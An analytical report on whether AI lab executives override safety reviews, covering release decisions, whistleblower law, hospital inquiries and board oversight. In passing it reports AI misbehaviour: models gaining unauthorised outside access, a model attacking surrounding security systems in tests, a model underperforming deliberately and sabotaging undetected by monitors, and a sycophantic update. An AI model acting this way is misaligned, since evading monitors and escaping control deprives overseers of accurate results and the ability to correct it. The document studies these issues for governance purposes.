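The timing looks bad but doesn't prove an override. Anthropic published the change, and its policy at the time required the board to approve amendments. The company also applied the stricter protections as a precaution, before establishing that Claude Opus 4 needed them. The change would count as an override only if Anthropic could not have met the old standard by the release date. An outsider would need the company's security assessments to judge that.

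Google and xAI have been late with their public reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card, its report on the model, about three weeks later, explaining that the early version was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. A late report does not mean that a company skipped the tests, so neither case is good evidence of an override. But if an "experimental" model can reach the public before its report is due, an executive who wants a quick release has a reason to call more models experimental.

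At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. He may not have recognised the lawyer's term. If he was unfamiliar with the cards themselves, xAI's staff may have been free to write what they liked in them, but their findings probably had little influence on his decisions.

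### OpenAI reorganises its safety staff

OpenAI dissolved two safety teams in 2024, the superalignment team and the AGI Readiness team. The AGI Readiness team studied the risks of highly capable AI and how to reduce them. Campbell, who was on that team, testified that the company offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs there. She saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left.

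Tech Brew reports that when asked about OpenAI's direction, Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety work. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

A second round of changes came in 2026. In July, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving in a reorganisation, and the role was going to an executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed several other departures, including those of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year.

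Putting one executive in charge of both research and safety could strengthen or weaken safety. That executive can stop a training run directly, whereas a separate head of safety might have to persuade a colleague. But the arrangement also makes someone under heavy pressure to move quickly responsible for enforcing the safety process. When two people hold the roles, a conflict between speed and safety leads to an argument that others may hear, but one person holding both may settle it without anyone else knowing.

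OpenAI still disputes the Financial Times report that it disbanded its Preparedness team. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* presents the disbanding as fact and adds that other groups took over the duties, but it is an automated summary of news coverage, so it does not independently confirm the report. OpenAI had hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic only in February, when Altman said the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight".

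Even if the report is right, nobody has identified a model that was released because the team was gone. OpenAI delayed Astra just after these changes, which counts against the theory that it reorganised its safety staff to make it easier to release Astra. The delay is weaker evidence of how OpenAI will act in the long run, because it followed a break-in that had publicly embarrassed the company, and the next difficult decision may come when OpenAI is under less public scrutiny.

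### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. According to thezvi, Anthropic worked with leading cybersecurity companies to repair the flaws and did not offer the model to the public. The company gave up sales, at least for a time. But a chief executive can accept a limited release more easily than no release, since the company still has customers for the model and can present the restriction as a public service.

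OpenAI gave up more when it delayed Astra in August. It lost training time. It also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After restarting its large training run, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. It released Astra's advanced cybersecurity features first to a small group of testers.

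There is some evidence that the extra work was worthwhile. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model faces very hard tasks and can attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Some of that improvement came from training methods that OpenAI was already developing before the delay, so the delay explains only part of it.

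OpenAI also released Astra with a known problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and in other tests Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor. A more cautious leadership could still have treated the sabotage and underperformance results as a reason to wait. Because OpenAI published the findings, outsiders can disagree with the decision to release, but they can't tell whether anyone on the SAG opposed it.

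Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision on about 24 September, three weeks after the original Astra came out. This is the clearest example of restraint at OpenAI, because the company had a finished model and did not release it. It was also a relatively small sacrifice, since customers already had a very similar model. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether the reviewers had recommended holding the model back or the leadership had reached that view itself.

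### Did the process bind the executives?

The process influenced OpenAI's executives in August, but it did not force them to stop. OpenAI had published its definition of the Critical level and its commitment to halt there before it had a model that might meet the definition. When tests suggested that Astra might be Critical, the company announced the result in those terms. If it had said nothing and carried on, critics and its own staff could have quoted the framework against it, which gave executives more reason not to go ahead.

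But much of the restraint had other causes. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra. The framework didn't list safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI's leaders set the requirements during the delay and then judged that the company had met them. They didn't need anyone outside the leadership to agree to either decision.

OpenAI's leadership also had practical reasons to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He considered the effort legitimate, and a company can want both to be careful and to keep its staff. But a chief executive who stops because researchers might leave may not stop when they are less worried or easier to replace.

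That month, Anthropic was also responding to its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Days before OpenAI announced its new measures, Anthropic published a 186-page report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards described there. The two labs had broadly similar incidents but reached opposite conclusions from their own evidence, and neither lab's rules determined the answer. Either may have been right, since the models and the incidents differed.

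Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. The events of August 2026 are mostly evidence about labs waiting by choice. A clear example of a lab being forced to wait would need reviewers who objected, a chief executive who wanted to release the model anyway, and a model that stayed unreleased. Murati's case comes closest, but the reviewers had not objected, and another executive had to get the model to them.

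OpenAI also missed a chance to bind itself in advance, because it did not finish its planned update of the Preparedness Framework before Astra reached Critical. In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, it judged Astra under the existing framework and mentioned no replacement. OpenAI therefore made its first decision about a Critical model under rules it had already described as out of date. The emergency measures were stricter than the old text, so relying on the old framework probably did not make Astra less safe, but it meant that the people who wanted to release the model were also choosing the standard it had to meet.

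### What never becomes public

These cases cannot show how often executives override safety reviews, because the public sees only an unusual selection of decisions. When reviewers ask for two more weeks, outsiders see only a model release, whether the chief executive agrees to the delay or quietly refuses it.

Suppose a lab's safety reviewers object to five releases in a year. The chief executive accepts three of the objections and rejects two, and one of the rejections leaks. The public record then contains one override and none of the three times she followed the reviewers' advice. Another lab would look more careful if its chief executive rejected all five of its reviewers' objections without a leak, then announced one delay that she had wanted anyway.

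The people who know how often safety bodies have halted or changed a release have not published the figures. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told reporters that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (Fortune, 2025). If it never has, every model may have been ready when it reached the committee, or the committee may have failed to act when one was not.

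Good and bad news also reach the public at very different speeds.

| What happened | When | When details became public | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its review | 2022 | June 2024 | A former employee and the press |
| Altman told the board that reviewers had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | Winter 2022 | 2025 | Insiders' accounts in Hagey's book |
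| Altman told Murati that a model could skip its review | 2023 | May 2026 under oath, after press reports | Murati's deposition |
| OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o | May 2024 | July 2024 | Employees |
| OpenAI released a sycophantic update despite testers' doubts | April 2025 | About a week later | OpenAI |
| OpenAI slowed work on Astra | August 2026 | The same month | OpenAI |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | The same month | OpenAI |

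OpenAI announced its own restraint almost immediately. It also quickly explained the sycophantic update, but millions of people had already seen that failure. Cases that only insiders knew about took between two months and about three years to become public. Similar events from 2025 or 2026 may therefore still be secret, so the recent record probably looks better now than it will in a few years.

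In a 2024 letter, Senator Warren's office asked OpenAI for an account of every time a product had bypassed the company's safety protocols, and for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when others could overrule them. Without such information from each lab, a comparison between companies mostly reflects how much has leaked. Anthropic and Google have fewer public cases than OpenAI, which could be because their executives interfere less or because their former executives have not yet had to testify under oath.

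## Can employees raise an alarm over their executives' heads?

Employees at AI labs now have some legal protection if they report an executive, but few of the people who would receive the report could stop a release. To prevent harm, a report usually has to lead to action before the model is released.

An employee who wants to go over the chief executive's head has to be able to report without losing her job or her shares, and her report has to reach someone the chief executive doesn't control and who can stop the release. A reporting channel can meet some of these conditions and not others. A hotline, for example, might keep her name secret but send her warning to a lawyer who works for the chief executive.

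### Two hospitals where managers resisted

The person who needs to speak up at the bedside is usually a junior member of staff. But in the cases examined by two of England's best-known hospital inquiries, consultants (senior doctors) raised the alarm and management resisted.

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988. He soon noticed that heart operations on babies took longer there than at his previous hospital, and that more of the babies died. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, about the death rate. By Bolsin's account, James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, rebuked him for the letter. Wisheart later became the hospital's medical director, which made him the obvious person to hear complaints about the surgery.

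Bolsin and a colleague collected their own figures over the next few years. In January 1995 the unit planned a complex operation on Joshua Loveday, aged 18 months. At a staff meeting the evening before, Bolsin argued against going ahead. A doctor at the Department of Health also contacted Roylance to urge caution. Roylance thought a manager should not interfere in a clinical decision. He let the operation proceed, and Joshua died.

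Ian Kennedy's public inquiry concluded in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical unit. By then the General Medical Council had struck Roylance and Wisheart off the medical register, and Bolsin had moved to Australia.

Roylance's principle was reasonable, since few patients would want an administrator to choose their operation. But he could have postponed the surgery without judging it himself, and asked surgeons from another hospital to look at the figures. The Department of Health doctor was outside Roylance's control, but could only advise him.

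Consultants at the Countess of Chester Hospital became concerned about a nurse, Lucy Letby, after several babies died or collapsed unexpectedly on the neonatal unit from June 2015. The lead consultant, Stephen Brearey, noticed that she had been on duty each time. In February 2016 he asked the medical director and the director of nursing for an urgent meeting, which took place in May. In June, two of three triplet brothers died on consecutive days. Brearey told the Thirlwall Inquiry, the public inquiry into events at the hospital, that he then asked the duty executive to keep Letby off the unit and that the executive refused.

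Executives moved Letby to office work in July 2016, but commissioned reviews instead of calling the police. Letby filed a grievance and won. In early 2017 the executives told the consultants to apologise to her in writing, and they did. The hospital went to the police that spring. Juries later convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others.

The former executives told the inquiry that the consultants had offered little evidence against the nurse, Lucy Letby, beyond a coincidence of shifts, and that as executives they also had a duty to be fair to her. Her convictions are now in dispute. In February 2025 an international panel of doctors said it had found no medical evidence of murder, and Letby's lawyers asked the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice to take up her case.

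The executives seem to have handled the warning poorly whether or not Letby is guilty. If she is guilty, it took a year from the first suspicions to remove her. If she is innocent, an early investigation by people with forensic expertise might have cleared her. The executives pressed the consultants to apologise before anyone with the power and skill to look into a possible crime had investigated.

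Both groups of consultants could reach the people in charge, and both had more standing than a nurse or a junior doctor. In 1998, well before the events at Chester, Britain had also given whistleblowers a legal right to compensation for retaliation. But the consultants had no one independent of management who was required to act on what they said.

### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England tried to provide part of this through Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. Robert Francis, a barrister who had led an inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, recommended them in 2015, and from 2016 the standard NHS contract required every hospital trust to appoint one. A guardian is a member of staff to whom anyone in the trust can take a concern in confidence. The guardian passes it to someone who can deal with it, checks what happens and reports regularly to the trust's board. A National Guardian's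 Office trained the guardians and published figures on their work.

Staff use guardians heavily, bringing them more than 30,000 cases in 2023–24. Just under a fifth involved patient safety, and complaints about colleagues' behaviour were more common. Those complaints are still relevant to safety, because a surgeon who bullies nurses also discourages them from questioning him. But a guardian with many complaints about rude managers may have little time for one about a dangerous operation.

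Jones, Maben and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians for an evaluation published in 2022. They found that trusts had set up the role in very different ways, and that many guardians had too little time for it. One trust might have a full-time guardian with direct access to the chief executive, while another might give the role to a nurse on top of her normal job.

The NHS staff survey suggests that guardians, if they have made any difference, have done more to protect staff from reprisals than to get concerns addressed. In recent years about six in ten staff have said they feel safe speaking up about anything that concerns them, but only about half have been confident that their organisation would address the concern. The survey can't isolate the guardians' effect, but its results fit the earlier research, in which people stayed silent because they thought speaking up was futile as well as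 because they were afraid.

A guardian is also an employee of the trust and has no power to stop an operation or suspend a surgeon. If a complaint is about the chief executive, she can take it to the board or an outside regulator, but at some risk to her job. In July 2025 the government said it would close the National Guardian's Office as part of a plan to reduce the number of patient safety bodies, though trusts would keep their local guardians. That probably leaves a local guardian with less support in a dispute with her management.

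### What the labs promise their staff

Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024 and refused to sign, although nearly $2 million in shares was at stake.

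Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his equity only because a journalist found out about the terms. The following month, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

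In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy. Staff can take a concern to a manager, to the legal or human resources department, or to an anonymous hotline. OpenAI promises not to retaliate and confirms that confidentiality agreements don't prevent staff from reporting to government agencies. The policy is a clear improvement on the old terms, but most of the people who handle reports work for the executives. That is tolerable when a complaint concerns a middle manager, but much less so when it concerns the chief executive.

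Anthropic dealt with this problem more directly in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously report violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's conduct would go to the board. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns about the company or from revealing that the agreements existed. But the reporting channel was for violations of the policy, so a tester who thought that Anthropic had followed its rules and still reached a reckless conclusion would have had a harder time using it.

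Google relies mainly on its company-wide code of conduct, which was not written for AI safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, among the labs it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Unpublished policies may still be good, but outsiders can't check whether a report about the chief executive would go to someone else.

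### California's protection for safety staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. Under the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not retaliate against certain employees for reporting a danger, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee doesn't have to be right, but must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the lab has broken the law's transparency rules.

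The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* limits its whistleblower protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model theft that causes harm. A biosecurity tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer on the product team who finds a frightening result probably doesn't, nor does a contractor. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees if they report a legal violation.

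It also matters whom an employee tells. She can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague in a covered safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside testers.

Large labs must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the lab must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The lab does not have to share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

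This part of the law comes closest to letting an employee go over a chief executive's head, because it sends her warning to the board even if she doesn't know a director. It has two weaknesses. First, the exclusion depends on alleging wrongdoing, and OpenAI's rules don't forbid a chief executive from rejecting the safety reviewers' advice. If a tester reports only that the model is dangerous, her report may therefore go to the chief executive along with everyone else. Second, anonymity won't protect her much if only four people ran the test.

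The other weakness is speed. Suppose she files a report on 2 April about a model that the lab will release on the 16th. The lab could send her first update on 2 May, tell the directors at the end of June, and still meet both deadlines.

If a lab does retaliate, the law gives the employee fairly strong protection. She has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The lab must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. But that order deals with how the lab treats her, and the lab can release the model in the meantime.

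### Protection in the European Union

The European Union protects more kinds of people. Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, explain that the EU's Whistleblowing Directive explicitly covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and people who have left, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. An employer that punishes a whistleblower must show that the punishment was unrelated to the report.

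Under the EU directive, a whistleblower can go straight to a public authority without first reporting to the company. In some circumstances she can also go public, for instance if the authority fails to respond within three months or she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger. EU countries have put the right to go public into national law in different ways, often with restrictions. Some had not fully implemented the directive when Koivula and Koch wrote, so a court in a given country may enforce less protection than the directive requires.

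Employees can also report to an authority with enforcement powers. The EU's AI Office set up a whistleblower channel in November 2025 (Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026)). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI can report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since August the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and require corrective measures. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

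Anyone with a professional connection can use the tool, but the directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their working relationship. Most of the people who test an American lab's models work in the United States, as do most of those who decide whether to release them. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco on a Californian contract could send the AI Office a file, but she would have to rely on American law if the company dismissed her for it.

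It is also unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a lab's internal use of a model. This is a significant gap, because an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack might have been reporting a danger from a model not yet on the market.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and no single federal law covers private-sector staff. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that employees of publicly traded companies may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud. A Google employee might therefore be protected if she reported that the company had misled shareholders about a model's risks, but probably not if she reported only that she thought the model too dangerous to release.

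This matters for overrides because most of them would be legal. No federal statute forbids a chief executive from giving testers four days to do three weeks of work. SB 53 requires a large lab to follow its published safety framework, so an employee who reports a breach is protected. But if the framework lets the chief executive skip the reviewers, as OpenAI's does, the employee may have no breach to report.

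SB 53 tries to fill the gap by protecting reports of danger as well as breaches, but only for catastrophic risks. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people by giving them bad medical advice, one at a time, would not meet the definition, and neither would the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

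Sayidali and colleagues favour a lower threshold, a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, safety or national security. Federal law has applied this standard to government employees for decades, and the researchers say courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. New York protects private-sector staff who report some dangers that break no law, but most states do not.

The U.S. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley with support from both parties, would bring that standard to AI companies. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, who report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a superior. A worker who won a retaliation case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, and her employer couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration. LawAI, a legal research group, considers the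 bill's most important feature to be its protection for people who report dangers that break no law.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still a proposal in August, when advocates were pressing for changes.

The bill's flawed wording would help executives because it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a whistleblower would then have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A lab could argue that it responded appropriately by holding a meeting and adding a filter. At OpenAI, the chief executive already decides whether safeguards are sufficient,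 and the bill's wording would encourage a court to start from that decision.

Their other proposals would help the people most likely to know about an override. The bill doesn't cover staff of independent testing organisations that work with a lab through a partnership, even though they may see the lab misreport their results. It doesn't protect an employee for refusing an order she reasonably believes is illegal. It also doesn't cover breaches of state law, and most American AI safety rules are state laws. A researcher who told a federal agency that a lab had broken SB 53 might have no protection under the federal bill.

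### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

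Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Balesni coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

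Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking a story to The Information about a technique that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work.

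OpenAI, however, said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including giving outside evaluators the access OpenAI had promised.

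OpenAI has a legitimate interest in strict rules. Its safety staff handle unpatched software flaws and details of how its models work, and a well-meaning researcher could still do damage by sending a file to the wrong person. An employer also has good reasons not to publish evidence about individual employees.

But OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals by 9 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Outsiders therefore don't know which documents the three supposedly mishandled, whether the rules were clear at the time, or whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others. According to the letter, staff were still writing some of the policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which would make a "clear" violation harder to establish, at least for Korbak. Nobody has shown either that the dismissals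 were retaliation or that they were justified.

It is also not established that the dismissals amounted to an override, because the three have not named a release or training run that they would have delayed. Their complaint is about how their former colleagues will now act. A tester who sees OpenAI dismiss its METR contact may hesitate to answer METR's next email, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds.

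OpenAI could reduce that effect without publishing anything. It could give the three its reasons in writing and let its independent board members examine the evidence. It could also tell remaining staff exactly what they may share with outside evaluators, as requested in the letter.

A lawsuit might settle some of the facts, but SB 53 fits the case badly. Although the three probably held jobs it covers, METR is not on its list of protected recipients, so Korbak's messages to METR would not count as protected reports, whatever their contents. He would have to show that OpenAI dismissed him partly for warning someone on the list, such as a manager. If he did, OpenAI would need strong evidence for its own account of the dismissal.

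In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees draw their own conclusions. Outsiders can't prove that it wasn't retaliation either, which is a reason for labs to have someone independent review the dismissal of anyone who has recently objected to a launch.

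### Resigning in public

Some employees raise the alarm by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the decision to resign.

Anthropic had argued the month before that it did not need to pause. After the resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk, the Center for AI Safety newsletter reported that month. Coxon's warning was about where the companies are heading, so reassurance about today's models doesn't fully answer it.

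By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The delay to Astra in August supports the claim about slowing down. Robinson's job let him see how the company turns test results into public statements, but his general criticism of its culture doesn't identify a decision that anyone could check.

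Resignations can get results that internal reports rarely do. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that three senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. But a person can resign only once, and the next release meeting will lack someone who might have objected. If the most worried people keep leaving, a chief executive may meet less resistance every year without removing anyone.

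### Who could stop the release

Each of these routes takes a warning somewhere different, and few lead to anyone who could act before a launch.

| Route | Whom it protects | Who receives the warning | What the recipient can do about a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | OpenAI's staff, by company promise | Managers, legal or human resources staff, or a hotline | Investigate, and ask the leadership to wait |
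| Anonymous channel under SB 53 | Safety staff at large labs | The lab, then its officers and directors each quarter | The board can reverse the chief executive's decision |
| Report to the authorities under SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier labs | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Investigate; the whistleblower section adds no power to halt a release |
| The EU's AI Office | People whose working relationship falls under EU law | The AI Office | Demand documents and model access, require corrective measures, impose fines |
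| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former staff and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or superiors | The bill adds no power to halt a release |
| Resigning or going public | Few people, except in limited cases in the EU | Everyone | Nothing directly |

The whistleblower laws mainly protect employees from retaliation, which is sensible because people who expect punishment will stay silent. They do less to get an employee's warning to someone independent, and almost nothing to make that person act by a deadline. An employee who wins a retaliation case can get her job and salary back years after the model was released.

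When a release is two weeks away, the board is the most promising place to raise an alarm, because it is close at hand and can overrule the chief executive. But the quickest way to reach it is informal, as when an employee told Tasha McCauley about the GPT-4 test in India. SB 53 might protect such a conversation today, since it covers reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee". A director arguably fits that description, but the law doesn't say so, and a tester would risk a judge disagreeing.

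## Can boards, auditors and governments overrule a lab's chief executive?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. No board or outside auditor is publicly known to have stopped a release that a chief executive wanted. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, but he was back within five days.

To stop a release, a body has to find out about the danger in time, have the power to act, and be hard for the chief executive to remove.

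| Body | What it knows | Can it stop a release? | Who can remove it or end its role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Management's briefings, and full findings from at least one outside evaluator | Yes | The board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | What the company reports to it | No, but it elects directors who can | A supermajority of stockholders, under the terms of 2023 |
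| Evaluators such as METR | What the lab agrees to show them | No | The lab |
| California's attorney general | Published documents, whistleblowers' reports and evidence from lawsuits | Only through a court | California's voters |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Labs' reports on their models, and whatever else it demands | Yes, within the EU | The Commission |
| The US Commerce Department | Models that labs submit before release | Yes, as it showed in June 2026 | The president |

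### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Altman. The nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote, so formally nobody could reverse the decision.

The directors said Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Besides the disputes over safety reviews, Toner later cited the launch of ChatGPT, which she said the board had learned about from Twitter. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she also accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety. All four directors concluded that they could no longer believe him.

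By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them. One of the signers was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The directors came under personal pressure too. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports Toner's account that a company lawyer told her she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately. Toner answered that even the destruction of OpenAI might be consistent with its mission. That may have been a correct reading of the nonprofit's charter, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Vinod Khosla, an early investor,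 publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philosophy that some of its followers apply to AI risk.

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft, which had no vote, made the staff's threat to leave believable because it could offer them jobs.

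The crisis is only indirect evidence about what would happen if a board blocked a release. Toner said the directors did not want to slow OpenAI's work but wanted to be able to supervise the company. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board agreed that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

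The directors also weakened their own position by giving staff almost no explanation and telling Microsoft only at the last minute. A board that could point to a failed safety test would have a better case, and a three-week delay hurts employees far less than losing a chief executive they like. Staff opinion may also have shifted. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing the development of frontier AI.

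Still, any OpenAI director who considers overruling Altman knows that the last attempt failed. Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 article that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One episode can't establish a rule that general, but the attempt failed even though OpenAI's structure gave the directors unusually strong powers.

### The committee that can halt a release

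OpenAI has since given part of its board the more specific power to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. It announced this power in September 2024, when it made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management. Altman, who had been a member since OpenAI created the committee that May, left at the same time.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened this power in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the two officials could have sued to block the change. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement, OpenAI agreed that the SSC would remain a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.

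The SSC doesn't have to accept the chief executive's judgement that safeguards are sufficient, and it doesn't need to show that anyone broke a rule.

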